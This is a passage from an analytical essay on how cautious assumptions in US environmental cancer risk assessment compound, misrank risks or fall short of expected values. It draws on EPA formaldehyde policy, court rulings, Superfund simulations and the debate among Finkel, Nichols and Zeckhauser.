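California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA 2026) disagrees, arguing that cancer risk depends on how long people breathe a carcinogen as well as on its concentration, so a limit based on brief irritation cannot rule out a cancer risk. The UCSF Program on Reproductive Health and the Environment adds that the evidence shows formaldehyde causes mutations, which is the usual reason for keeping the default assumption that cancer risk is proportional to dose at low doses.

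The draft also changes the safety factor, and the effect of that change is easier to judge. In 2024 the EPA started from 0.5 ppm and divided by a factor of 3 for differences between people, which gives about 0.17 ppm. The draft starts from 0.3 ppm and uses a factor of 1, which gives 0.3 ppm. The level at which the agency becomes concerned is therefore 80% higher, even though the starting point is lower. A worker who breathes 0.2 ppm would exceed the old level but not the new one.

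EPA officials say the factor can be removed because formaldehyde irritates on contact, so differences in how people's bodies process it should matter little, and because another advisory panel had said that no factor was needed. But in one of the four key studies in the agency's own table, volunteers reported discomfort at 0.24 ppm after the first two hours. In another, unusually sensitive volunteers reported more irritation at 0.3 ppm with short peaks of 0.6 ppm. A limit of 0.3 ppm leaves no safety margin for such people, or for anyone more sensitive than the volunteers. The EPA still concludes that formaldehyde poses an unreasonable risk, but workers' inhalation exposure in five kinds of use would no longer count towards that finding.

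The agency is also turning away from its main source of toxicity values, the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), a database it set up in 1985. On April 27, 2026, EPA deputy administrator David Fotouhi told staff to review past decisions that relied on IRIS. His memo cited complaints that IRIS had "historically conservatively estimated" hazards and so inflated concern about them, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Directed a Shift Away from Using IRIS Values* (2026). The memo itself, EPA's *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (2026), says that Congress never authorised the programme. Two months earlier, the head of the American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, had called for eliminating IRIS, according to Bloomberg Government's *Industry Group Seeks to End Use of Certain EPA Toxicity Values* (2026).

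Critics expect the change to spread. In *The Trump Administration's Pro-Cancer Agenda* (2026), a campaign document, the Natural Resources Defense Council predicts that the agency will next find a safe level for hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer. BakenRa and Lasher (2026), in *EPA ignores major health risks from common flame retardant*, object that a June 2026 draft already assumes a safe level for TBBPA, a flame retardant that California lists as a carcinogen.

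In *Good Science, Bad Regulation, and Toxic Risk Assessment* (1988), the law professor Latin described how Reagan administration officials justified new cancer guidelines as "good science", while critics called them deregulation in disguise. Latin thought both sides might be partly right. He warned that when science cannot give a reliable answer, agencies that insist on the best current science will tend to protect the public less, without anyone openly deciding to.

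### What the courts allow

Three court decisions established how far American agencies may lean towards caution, and what they have to show first.

In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), makers of lead additives challenged an order to reduce the lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act let the EPA regulate fuels whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the manufacturers said this required proof of harm. The federal appeals court in Washington held that endangering people means putting them at risk, so the agency could act before it had proof, drawing reasonable conclusions from incomplete and conflicting studies. Congress endorsed this reading the following year.

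The Supreme Court limited how far regulators can rely on conservative assumptions in the benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the permitted level of benzene in workplaces from 10 ppm to 1. It reasoned that benzene causes leukaemia, that no level of a carcinogen is known to be safe, and that the limit should therefore be as low as industry could manage. The Court struck the rule down. Four justices wrote that the agency must first show that the existing level posed a *significant* risk. But they said the agency did not need scientific certainty, and could use conservative assumptions in reading the data as long as reputable scientific opinion supported them.

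In *NRDC v. EPA* (1987), an environmental group challenged the EPA's handling of vinyl chloride, a carcinogenic gas. The Clean Air Act required an "ample margin of safety", but the agency had mainly considered which controls were available and affordable. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the EPA must first decide what level of risk is safe, which need not be zero, without considering cost. The agency can then set a tighter limit to provide the ample margin, and may consider cost when it does. Two years later, the EPA decided it would generally accept a lifetime cancer risk of up to about one in 10,000 for the most exposed person, while trying to keep as many people as possible below one in a million.

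The benzene and vinyl chloride decisions pushed agencies towards numerical estimates, since it is hard to show that a risk is significant or acceptable without estimating its size. Latin complained that judges had demanded such numbers without asking whether anyone knew enough to produce them. He noted that rival estimates of saccharin's risk differed by a factor of more than a million.

These decisions allow protective assumptions but do not require particular ones. Congress has occasionally done so. A 1996 law requires the EPA to apply an extra tenfold factor for infants and children when it sets limits for pesticides in food, unless reliable data support a different margin. No similar law requires the straight line for cancer or the factor of 3 for formaldehyde. An agency can drop them, even if the result is less cautious, as long as it gives adequate reasons and meets the relevant statute's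 requirements for evidence.

### Missing defaults

These rules apply only once somebody assesses a chemical. In 1994 the Clean Air Act listed 189 hazardous air pollutants, and the National Academies committee found that the EPA had numerical cancer estimates for 51 of them. If a factory emits ten pollutants and only four have estimates, an assessor who adds up the cancer risk includes four protective estimates and in effect counts the other six as zero, even though nobody has concluded that those six are harmless. The committee called such gaps *missing defaults* and asked the EPA to state every assumption it was making, including what it did when it had no rule.

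The committee also used metals as an example. The EPA listed refinery dust and two particular nickel compounds as known or probable carcinogens. It acknowledged that all nickel compounds might be carcinogenic if nickel itself was the cause, but it did not list the rest. For cadmium, however, it applied one estimate to every compound. The agency had no rule for how far suspicion of one compound should extend to related ones. Even for chemicals it assessed, the EPA did not always use the most protective number available. It based its cadmium estimate on studies of exposed workers, when the best animal study would have produced an estimate 50 times as high.

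The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) returned to the problem 15 years later. It observed that chemicals without adequate studies do not affect decisions about places such as toxic waste sites, where the few well-studied chemicals dominate the assessment. It found that the cancer procedure also lacked a default. A reference dose includes a factor for differences between people, but the standard cancer estimate has no such factor apart from the adjustment for children, so it treats adults as equally susceptible even though they vary.

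One remedy would be to assume that an untested chemical is as dangerous as the typical tested chemical of its type. This would probably overestimate the danger, since scientists tend to test chemicals they already suspect. But an estimate of zero is almost certainly too low for untested chemicals as a group, and an explicit guess would at least give manufacturers a reason to test.

Rules about what to test can create the same blind spot. *Heuristics structure and pervade formal risk assessment* (MacGillivray, 2014) lists the shortcuts that the EPA uses to decide which chemicals deserve attention. For instance, the agency exempts very heavy polymers from tests for hormonal effects, because such large molecules are unlikely to reach the relevant tissues. It can require certain toxicity tests when a company expects to make at least 100,000 kilograms of a new chemical a year. These are sensible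 ways to choose, since the agency cannot study everything, but a shortcut that wrongly clears a chemical is hard to correct because nobody then collects the data that would reveal the mistake. The 1994 committee said that screening therefore has to be especially cautious, and it doubted that the EPA's screening was.

Careful assessment is also slow. Boyd (2024) writes in *De-Risking Environmental Law* that basic safety information is still lacking for the vast majority of industrial chemicals in use. The EPA's reassessment of the cancer risk from dioxin has lasted more than 30 years and produced estimates that differ a thousandfold. Each further round of study may improve the risk estimate for one chemical while thousands of others still have none.

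The EPA can also stop publishing risk estimates. For more than 20 years it published estimates of the cancer risk from air pollution across the country, and researchers used them to identify plants that endangered their neighbours by emitting ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic gas used to sterilise medical equipment. Mulkey (2026) reported in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* that the agency's latest release left out the risk estimates and kept the raw pollution figures. People who live near such a plant can still look up the pollution, but they have to work out their cancer risk themselves.

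## What happens when cautious assumptions are multiplied

To estimate the cancer risk from a factory, an assessor multiplies several inputs, such as how much the factory emits, how much of that reaches people, how long they breathe it and how likely each unit of dose is to cause cancer. If the assessor picks a cautious value for each input, the overstatements multiply too, which critics call *compounded conservatism*. Nichols and Zeckhauser illustrated this with a risk that is the product of five independent factors. Because the factors are independent, the expected risk is the product of their expected values, so setting each factor at twice its expected value makes the estimate 2⁵, or 32, times the expected risk. Doubling any one factor looks like ordinary prudence, but an administrator who sees only the final number cannot tell how much it overstates the expected risk.

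The EPA made cautious assumptions well before it extrapolated from rats to people. According to Nichols and Zeckhauser, it often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. It assumed that a new dye would stay in use for 40 years, although the average dye lasted less than a third as long. In the late 1970s it made benzene from maleic anhydride plants a priority because of emission estimates about five times as high as its final ones. To model how the gas spread, it used weather data from Pittsburgh, where the weather often keeps pollution near the ground. The industry redid the calculation with local weather data and concluded that the EPA's figures were more than 50% too high on average. Together, the emission and weather errors would multiply the estimated risk by about 7.5. The agency also assumed that the most exposed individual spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot.

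Their other example was perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid. A group of decision analysts considered two options for each of three choices: rat or mouse data, scaling by weight or by surface area, and a nonlinear or linear dose-response model. The highest resulting estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. Nobody knew which combination was best, but the EPA's standard procedure would have picked the one that gave the highest estimate. Scaling accounts for a factor of 13 at most, so most of the range comes from the choice of animal and dose-response model. The range reflects how little anyone knew about the chemical. The highest estimate could still have been right, and judging how extreme it was requires knowing how likely the alternatives were.

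### The percentile of a product

Agencies usually set a cautious input at a high percentile, often the 95th, rather than at a multiple of its mean. Multiplying several 95th percentiles gives a result whose own percentile depends on the shapes of the inputs' distributions. Risk analysts often assume a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal bell curve. This distribution has a long upper tail and suits quantities that cannot be negative and that people know only to within some factor.

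Let *m* be the median of such a quantity and σ the standard deviation of its natural logarithm. If σ is 1, the true value has about a two-thirds chance of lying within a factor of 2.7 of the median. Let *z*ₚ be the number of standard deviations above the centre at which a normal curve reaches percentile *p*, which is 1.645 for the 95th. Then:

percentile *p* = *m* × exp(*z*ₚσ)

mean = *m* × exp(σ²/2)

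Now multiply *n* independent inputs that all have the same σ. Their logarithms add up to another normal distribution. The variances add, so the standard deviation of the total is √*n* × σ. But an assessor who sets every input at percentile *p* moves the total up by *n* × *z*ₚσ. Dividing the second figure by the first puts the estimate √*n* × *z*ₚ standard deviations above the median, so its percentile is

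Φ(√*n* × *z*ₚ)

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a percentile. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, analysed the lognormal case in this way because earlier writers had tended to rely on particular numerical examples. The result applies to any risk calculated as a chain of multiplied inputs, including the risk of AI misuse.

The table gives the result when every input is at its 95th percentile and has a σ of 1.

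| Number of inputs | Percentile of the product | Estimate ÷ true 95th percentile | Estimate ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 99.0th | 2.6 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 99.8th | 8 | 31 |
| 5 | 99.99th | 94 | 306 |

With five inputs, the estimate is about 3,700 times the median risk. The true 95th percentile is only about 40 times the median, and the mean is about 12 times the median.

When five inputs are each set at their 95th percentile, the chance that the estimate is too low is about one in 8,500. Multiplying the five 5% chances together gives about one in three million, which exaggerates the effect because it is the chance that all five inputs are above their 95th percentiles. The risk can exceed the estimate without that happening, because one very high input can make up for a moderate one. A 2004 EPA staff paper summarised critics as saying that multiplying two 95th percentiles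 gives a result above the 99th percentile and multiplying three gives one above the 99.9th. For equal spreads, the correct figures are 99.0 and 99.8, so the critics were nearly right.

The percentile in the table does not depend on σ, as long as all the inputs have the same one. If one input is much more uncertain than the others, there is less compounding. Suppose one input has a σ of 2 and the other four have 0.25. The product of their 95th percentiles then sits at about the 99.2th percentile and is less than five times the true 95th. (Because the overstatement differs so much from case to case, it can also put risks in the wrong order.)

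An assessor who wants the 95th percentile of the final risk can choose less extreme inputs. With five equally uncertain inputs, each should be at about its 77th percentile. The assessor can also combine the uncertainties before applying them. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* does this for perchloroethylene's effects other than cancer, using a World Health Organization procedure. The calculation starts from 3.6 parts per million (ppm), and the 95th percentile of the uncertainty in that figure is 1.89 times its median. Dividing by 9.7 to allow for the most sensitive 1% of people gives 0.37 ppm, but the 9.7 is also uncertain, by a factor of 4.3. Multiplying the two uncertainty factors would give 8.1 and a limit of about 0.05 ppm. The procedure instead squares their logarithms, adds the squares, takes the square root and converts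 back from logarithms, which gives a combined factor of about 4.9 and a limit of 0.08 ppm.

### What assessors found at waste sites

The main argument over compounding in practice concerned Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, pointed out that the EPA had already decided how cautious to be. Its goal was an added cancer risk between one in 10,000 and one in a million after a clean-up, with no more than 5–10% of the people exposed facing a risk above the goal. But assessors following the agency's guidance had to combine so many high values that the clean-ups would protect people far more than this.

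They tested this by *Monte Carlo simulation*, which recalculates a risk many times with inputs drawn at random from their distributions. Poulter (1998), in *Monte Carlo Simulation in Environmental Risk Assessment*, reports one of their comparisons, for people who swallow soil contaminated with chloroform. New Jersey's environmental agency had used upper-bound values for three exposure factors and estimated a risk of 8.3 in a million. The simulation's 95th percentile was 0.95 in a million, almost nine times lower. That is close to the table's factor of 8 for three inputs, although the state's upper bounds were not necessarily 95th percentiles. With a goal of one in a million, only the agency's estimate would require a clean-up.

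Poulter explains that such estimates can be unrealistic because the children who eat the most soil are unlikely to eat only the most contaminated soil. She concludes that point estimates built from high-end inputs commonly exceed the simulated 95th percentile, sometimes by a factor of 100 or more.

Other comparisons found much less overstatement. Poulter also cites Smith (1994), who followed the EPA's guidance at a Superfund site and got point estimates close to the simulated 95th percentile. In *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Cullen (1994) reanalysed five published simulations using two measures of compounding. One was the percentile that the point estimate reached, and the other was the ratio of the point estimate to the same percentile of the simulated risk, as in the third column of the table. Cullen found that conservatism compounded dramatically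 in some cases and much less in others.

The guidance itself may explain some of this disagreement. Assessors often used a high value for soil intake or concentration but an average for body weight or lifespan. With five equally uncertain inputs, setting two at the 95th percentile and the rest at their medians puts the estimate at the 93rd percentile, while setting three at the 95th puts it at the 98.6th. In its 2004 paper, the EPA defended combining high and central values as a way to reach the upper part of the range of risk, which it took to begin around the 90th percentile. Whether this worked depended on how many inputs assessors set high and which ones, so results could differ from site to site under the same guidance.

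*Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), by a National Research Council committee that included Finkel, describes two more cases. The EPA's risk estimate for a coal-fired power plant was only at the 83rd percentile of a simulated distribution. The 95th percentile was 2.5 times as high, and there was about a 1% chance that the EPA's figure was more than ten times too low. For the person most exposed to a source of butadiene, an industrial gas, the EPA estimated a risk of about 0.1, while an outside study put the reasonable worst case at 0.0015, nearly 70 times lower. But the outside study mixed incompatible models of how strongly butadiene causes cancer, so its distribution could not show which percentile the EPA's estimate reached.

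Both simulations also mixed *variability*, meaning real differences between people, with uncertainty about facts. The Superfund goal concerned the share of people above a certain risk, which is a matter of variability. When a simulation puts both into one distribution, readers can't tell whether its 95th percentile means that 5% of people face a higher risk or that there is a 5% chance that everyone does.

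Finkel agreed that some complaints of this kind were legitimate. An assessor who aims for the 95th percentile and lands at the 99.9th has made a mistake, however much caution one favours. But he saw little evidence that the EPA's estimates were usually much higher than a reasonable 95th or 99th percentile. These studies don't settle the matter, because they are few and their sites weren't chosen to represent the whole programme. They do show that an estimate's percentile can't be inferred from the number of steps that look cautious.

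### When the mean is higher than the cautious estimate

Finkel's main reply, in a 1989 article, was mathematical. He granted that the product of five 95th percentiles has much less than a 5% chance of being too low, but he thought critics were confusing the probability of an error with its size. If the rare underestimates are large enough, an estimate that is almost certainly too high can still be below the average.

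In an example from the National Research Council, an assessor puts a risk at one in 100,000, give or take a factor of 100. The average of the two extremes, one in 1,000 and one in 10 million, is about one in 2,000. The low possibility hardly affects the average, so the two possible errors don't cancel out, although people tend to think they do.

For a lognormal input, the mean is above percentile *p* when σ²/2 is greater than *z*ₚσ, that is, when

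σ > 2*z*ₚ

The mean of a lognormal distribution exceeds its 95th percentile when the standard deviation of the logarithm is above about 3.3, so that one standard deviation is a factor of 27 in either direction. Finkel gave similar figures. If the uncertainty is a factor of 10 either way, the mean is 14 times the median and the 90th percentile is 19 times the median. At a factor of 25, the mean and the 95th percentile are nearly equal.

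Above the threshold, a longer chain makes the shortfall worse. If σ is 4, the 95th percentile of an input is about 720 times its median, and the mean is about 2,980 times the median. Multiplying five such inputs, each at its 95th percentile, gives an estimate at the 99.99th percentile of the risk, but the mean is still about 1,200 times higher. A critic could therefore be right to call the estimate absurdly cautious even though, as Finkel could reply, it is far below the average.

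Few single inputs seem to be that uncertain. The following table uses figures from the National Research Council and Finkel, along with the perchloroethylene range and the millionfold range of saccharin estimates. It relies on the rough assumption that these two ranges cover the middle 90% of their distributions.

| Quantity | σ | 95th percentile ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer rate in mice, when 10 of 50 developed leukaemia | 0.2 | 1.4 |
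| Emissions estimated from tests at the plant | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Radon in Pennsylvania homes | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Emissions estimated from standard factors, without tests | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Cancer risk from perchloroethylene | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Cancer risk from saccharin | 4.2 | 0.15 |

Finkel's own example of a lopsided quantity was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average was about 10 picocuries per litre, and only about a fifth of homes were above it. Even so, the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution with that shape is nearly four times the mean. The radon figures describe differences between houses and the other rows describe uncertainty, but the arithmetic is the same. Only the last row is past the threshold. It covers the whole extrapolation from animals to people at low doses, rather than one measured input, and scientists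 disagree about which model to use for it.

The first five rows support the critics, but they also show a limit on how far a 95th percentile can overstate the mean. For a lognormal distribution, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the mean peaks at about 3.9, when σ is 1.645, and falls as σ increases further. Multiplying five independent inputs at their 95th percentiles can therefore overstate the mean of the product by a factor of up to about 870.

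The reply also works better against mild caution. The mean of a lognormal distribution passes the 75th percentile at a σ of only 1.35, so an assessor who used that percentile for radon or for untested emissions would be using a value below the mean. The reply doesn't apply to Nichols and Zeckhauser's factor of 32, because their assessor starts from the means and doubles them. But their example assumes quite a lot of caution at each step, since twice the mean of a lognormal distribution is always at or above the 88th percentile.

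When σ is very large, Finkel's result depends on a part of the distribution that nobody has observed. At a σ of 4, half of the mean comes from values more than about nine million times the median, which have a combined probability of about one in 32,000. No animal study or survey of experts can establish how likely such values are. Some may also be impossible. If the quantity is one person's risk of cancer and the median is one in 100,000, nine million times the median is about 90, but a probability cannot exceed 1. If the assessor counts every value above 1 as 1, the mean falls from 2,980 times the median to about 590 times, which is below the 95th percentile again. So for an individual's risk, the 95th percentile can remain above the mean even when σ is well past the threshold.

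The National Research Council also warned against averaging across rival theories. If one theory implies no deaths and another implies 2,000, and they are equally likely, the mean is 1,000, which neither theory predicts. The Council compared using such a mean to sending relief workers to Alabama because a hurricane would hit either New Orleans or Tampa. The saccharin row contains this kind of disagreement. A very high mean can still be a good reason to worry about a chemical, but when theories disagree like this, a decision-maker should also hear how likely each one is and what it predicts.

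### Inputs that rise together

All of these calculations assume that the inputs are independent, but often they are not. For example, a child who spends more days in a contaminated garden may also swallow more soil each day there.

If the logarithms of every pair of inputs have correlation ρ, the estimate is no longer √*n* × *z*ₚ standard deviations above the median but

*z*ₚ × √(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ))

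When ρ is 1, all the inputs reach their 95th percentiles together, so the product of the 95th percentiles is the 95th percentile of the product and there is no compounding at all. A moderate correlation removes much of it. Take the five inputs with a σ of 1 again:

| | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the 95th percentiles, as a multiple of the median | 3,700 | 3,700 |
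| Percentile it reaches | 99.99th | 98.3th |
| True 95th percentile, as a multiple of the median | 40 | 580 |
| Mean, as a multiple of the median | 12 | 1,800 |

The cautious estimate is unchanged, but it is now about twice the mean instead of 306 times. Correlation also lowers the threshold in Finkel's argument. With five inputs and a correlation of 0.5, the mean exceeds the product of the 95th percentiles once σ is above 1.1, which is less than the uncertainty in emissions measured at a plant. This supports his position much better than the argument that relies on extremely uncertain inputs, but it requires all five inputs to be correlated.

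Negative correlations have the opposite effect. If heavy exposure to one source usually means light exposure to another, the high values rarely occur together, so an estimate that assumes they do is even more extreme than it would be if the inputs were independent.

This complicates the Superfund comparisons, which judged point estimates against simulations. Poulter notes that simple Monte Carlo simulations usually assume the inputs are independent. In the example above, a simulation that ignored the correlation would put the 95th percentile at 40 times the median instead of 580 times, and the point estimate would look 94 times too high instead of about six. Under EPA guidance on these simulations, analysts should discuss any moderate or strong correlations and allow for them. This is hard to do when each input was studied separately, because the data then don't show whether the inputs rise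 together.

Finkel gives an example of how replacing a cautious assumption with a figure based on data can mislead. The EPA traditionally assumed that people breathe a factory's pollution for 70 years. Data on how often people move house suggested about seven, which would cut the estimated lifetime dose by a factor of ten. But someone who moves away from one factory may well settle near another that emits the same or a similar carcinogen. The seven-year figure is based on more data, but it could be much less accurate than the 70-year one for a person who keeps living near such factories.

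### Steps left out of the chain

A chain can also contain assumptions that understate the risk, and some are hard to notice because they are omissions. Finkel pointed out that assessors often ignored indirect exposures, such as breathing chemicals that evaporate from hot water in the shower, and differences in people's susceptibility to cancer. Computer models of how pollution spreads also often predicted concentrations that were too low, especially over complicated terrain.

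A single omission can cancel a lot of caution. Suppose the five independent inputs each have a σ of 1, and the assessor sets two at the 95th percentile and the other three at their medians. The estimate is 27 times the median risk and more than twice the mean. If the assessor also left out exposures that would triple the risk, the same estimate is only at the 84th percentile once those exposures are included, and about a quarter below the mean.

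Using the median for every input causes a larger error of this kind. The product of the five medians is the median risk, but the mean risk is 12 times as high. So an assessor who replaces each cautious value with a "best estimate" may go from overstating the mean risk to understating it. Multiplying the means avoids this problem if the inputs are independent, because the product is then the mean risk.

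The most direct way to check whether errors in a chain cancel is to compare the result with what happened to people. Finkel cites one research group that compared cautious estimates from animal tests with cancer rates in people exposed to the same substances. The group found that the estimates and the rates agreed fairly well on average. Good data for the comparison existed for only about two dozen substances, such as vinyl chloride and chromium. Many of the human studies followed small groups of fairly healthy workers, so they may have understated the danger to everyone else. On the other hand, substances with good human data are often already known to cause cancer in people, so the comparison provides little evidence about chemicals that harm rats but not people. It also tests only the estimate of how dangerous a dose is, whereas many of the assumptions Nichols and Zeckhauser criticised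 concerned how large a dose people receive.

Without checks like these, a regulator who removes one cautious assumption cannot tell how cautious the resulting estimate is. In the late 1980s the EPA lowered its estimate of the cancer risk from methylene chloride, a solvent, by a factor of nine. Researchers at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences analysed the uncertainty and found that to reach the 95th percentile, the agency might well have needed to raise its old estimate by half.

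## Upper bounds, expected values and the case for leaving a default

Regulators use risk estimates to decide which dangers to deal with first, so overstating some risks more than others can lead them to choose the wrong one. Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that caution can make people less safe in this way. Suppose chemical A causes 20 cancers a year and chemical B causes 10. If assessors overstate A twofold and B tenfold, their estimates will be 40 cancers for A and 100 for B, and regulators will restrict B. If the two are rival pesticides, farmers who give up B will probably switch to A, which is twice as dangerous.

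### When caution misranks risks

If assessors overstated every risk by the same factor, their ranking would stay correct. The ranking changes only when the overstatements differ by more than the true risks do. In this example, the overstatements differ fivefold and the true risks twofold.

Conservative estimates can overstate some risks more than others for reasons unrelated to danger. An assessor who always uses the most sensitive species will tend to overstate a chemical's risk more if researchers have tested it on more species. Greater uncertainty also tends to increase the overstatement. Nichols and Zeckhauser note that experts on air bags considered a twofold difference between estimates of lives saved large, while estimates for carcinogens routinely differed by a factor of 100 or more. Always taking the high estimate therefore inflates cancer risks much more than the risks of driving.

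Agencies can also treat the same substance differently. The EPA based its cadmium estimate on studies of workers, though animal data would have given a much higher figure. Belzer reported in *The Peril and Promise of Risk Assessment* (1991) that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had instead based its proposed workplace limit for cadmium on an animal test, which implied ten times the risk found in a good study of people.

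Nichols and Zeckhauser's main real-world example was lead in petrol. When the EPA tightened the limit in 1985, it expected 150,000 fewer children to have potentially hazardous levels of lead in their blood, and possibly 5,000 fewer middle-aged men to die of cardiovascular disease each year. Critics objected that petrol with less lead would contain more benzene, which causes cancer.

The protective estimate for benzene was not comparable to the evidential estimate for lead. For benzene, assessors started from workers who had breathed several hundred parts per million, extrapolated in a straight line down to a few parts per billion, and applied the result to the whole population. For lead, they counted only effects that researchers had observed at or near current exposures. They left out possible harm to children with lower levels of lead in their blood, and they counted cardiovascular deaths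 only among white men aged 40 to 59, because the best data covered that group.

The EPA still made the right choice. Even with the protective method, the estimate was fewer than four cancers a year from benzene at service stations. Further analysis suggested that the rule would reduce benzene overall, because some drivers were putting leaded petrol into cars built for unleaded and ruining the catalytic converters that clean the exhaust. So the case shows that agencies compare risks on unequal terms, but not that this led them to a worse decision.

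*The Pebble Remains in the Master's Hand* (Finkel and Gray, 2021) describes how manufacturers who wanted to stop using bisphenol A, a chemical that regulators had assessed, turned to similar chemicals that nobody had assessed. The EPA later found that the substitutes used in till receipts and other thermal paper may have been more dangerous. If so, the ranking was wrong because a protective estimate for one chemical was compared with an implicit estimate of zero for the others. A lower estimate for bisphenol A would have narrowed the gap, but so would a rough provisional estimate for each substitute, which Finkel and Gray recommend.

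Belzer, then an economist at the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), gave two more examples. The EPA banned ethylene dibromide, a fumigant that kills mould on grain. Some of those moulds produce aflatoxin, a potent carcinogen, and by one estimate the aflatoxin in a single peanut butter sandwich carried about 75 times the cancer risk of a day's dietary exposure to the fumigant. The EPA also set such low limits for some chemicals in waste that people who recycled refrigerant gases faced expensive hazardous-waste rules. They could avoid these rules by releasing the gases into the air, and the agency quickly suspended the limits for refrigerants. In both cases the basic mistake was failing to consider what people would do instead. A regulator with perfectly accurate risk estimates could have made the same mistake.

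Finkel thought conservatism was more open to criticism for misranking risks than for exaggerating them all. In 1989 an environmental group estimated that Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, might give cancer to as many as 5,300 of the country's 22 million preschool children. Finkel pointed out that a "realistic" figure of 530 might be no more acceptable to the public.

His remedy was to keep the level of conservatism roughly constant and state it openly, which would limit ranking errors. If uncertainty is lognormal and σ is below about 3.3, the 95th percentile is between one and 3.9 times the mean, so two true 95th-percentile estimates can be in the wrong order only if the expected risks are within a factor of about four of each other. But assessors cannot hold the level constant without knowing what it is, and the level of the EPA's estimates varied from case to case.

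### The expected value as a remedy

Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted assessors to report the expected value of a risk. Suppose one set of assumptions puts a chemical's cancer risk at 1 in 100,000 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. Scientists think the first has a 90% chance of being right and the second 10%. The expected risk is

0.9 × 1/100,000 + 0.1 × 1/10,000 = 1.9/100,000

or about 2 in 100,000. This is almost twice the most likely figure and about a fifth of the upper one.

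A second example shows how an upper bound can mislead someone who cares only about safety. One chemical gives a person a 1 in 10,000 chance of cancer for each year of exposure. Another has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. The second looks worse to anyone who plans for the worst case, but its expected risk is 1 in 20,000, half that of the first. The person will either get cancer or not, and the second chemical makes it less likely. (A fixed percentile can also go wrong here. If the chance that the second chemical was dangerous were 4%, its 95th percentile would be zero, although its expected risk would still be 1 in 25,000.)

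People are often willing to pay to avoid risk, and Nichols and Zeckhauser accept that this is reasonable. A homeowner might pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire, although the expected loss is only $100. She pays the extra because losing her house would be a disaster, not because she overestimates the chance of fire. Similarly, if people dread cancer more than other causes of death, officials can give cancer deaths more weight without exaggerating their number.

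The choice is harder when many people share the same risk. If a million people were exposed to the first chemical, about 100 would get cancer each year. The second would probably cause no cancers, but there is a 5% chance it would cause 1,000. (Nichols and Zeckhauser's own figures for this case are ten times lower, apparently by mistake, but the ratio is the same.) Some people would choose the first chemical to rule out the larger disaster. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubted that 1,000 deaths from one cause are worse than 1,000 separate deaths. They added that even if they are worse, that is a reason to give disasters more weight, not to misreport their probability.

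Caution can enter the decision instead of the estimate, as an invented example shows. A pollution control costs $50 million, and society is willing to spend $10 million to prevent a death. The control has a 90% chance of preventing two deaths and a 10% chance of preventing 20. It is therefore expected to prevent 3.8 deaths, a benefit of $38 million, which is less than it costs. An official who saw only the upper bound would expect a benefit of $200 million and buy the control. An official who saw the expected value but thought that deaths from a known hazard were especially bad could value preventing each one at $15 million. That would raise the expected benefit to $57 million and justify buying the control, and the public could see that the decision depended on the extra weight given to these deaths.

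The mean is enough whenever costs and benefits are proportional to the risk. In this decision, an error of one death changes the net benefit by $10 million in either direction, so the percentile rule for choosing a cautious estimate does not apply.

Finkel replied that the public clearly does prefer one kind of error, perhaps because deaths are irreversible or because people especially regret harm they could have prevented. That may be true, but the official could allow for it by valuing deaths more highly. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* describes an analysis by Talbot Page (1978) that reaches a cautious rule in roughly this way. Page weighed the expected losses from false alarms against those from missed hazards. He concluded that when the possible harm is many times greater than the benefit, as with some food colourings, regulators may need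 only a reasonable doubt about safety to act.

#### Why the upper bound still has to come first

The expected value depends heavily on the unlikely high estimate. In the first example, the 10% chance of a 1 in 10,000 risk contributes more than half of the mean. If that upper figure were 1 in 1,000, the mean would be about 11 in 100,000, nearly six times as high and above the old upper bound. As Finkel argued, assessors therefore have to estimate the upper end before they can find the mean. A regulator who stops working on upper bounds to get "realistic" estimates will probably end up with the most likely value or the median instead of the mean.

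Critics of the EPA sometimes confused these figures. Belzer wrote that the upper bound for perchloroethylene, the dry-cleaning fluid, was about 35,000 times its expected value. That seems to be Nichols and Zeckhauser's figure for the ratio of the highest to the lowest of eight estimates. If the eight were equally likely, the highest would be at most eight times the expected value. Belzer's figure would be right only if the highest estimate had less than a 1 in 35,000 chance of being correct, and nobody knew enough about the chemical to say that.

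Nichols and Zeckhauser admitted that their proposal was a long-term goal. For the most important steps, such as extrapolating from animals to people, there are no data on how likely each assumption is, so assessors would have to ask experts for subjective probabilities. In the meantime, Nichols and Zeckhauser suggested using results from all the animals tested and changing how assessors fit the dose-response curve, which they thought could halve the overestimate of cancer risk. These changes lower the estimates, but without the probabilities nobody can tell whether the lower estimates are closer to the mean.

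### Finkel's plausible conservatism

In 1994 the National Research Council committee on air pollutants could not agree on how the EPA should choose its default assumptions or when it should abandon them, so it printed two opposing appendices. Finkel wrote one, and McClellan and North wrote the other, which the National Academies published as a reply to his.

Finkel first separated two complaints that people often confuse. A critic who calls an estimate too conservative may disagree with the assessor about how much caution is right, or may think the assessor has overshot by mistake. Finkel defended deliberate prudence but opposed accidental misestimation as much as the critics did.

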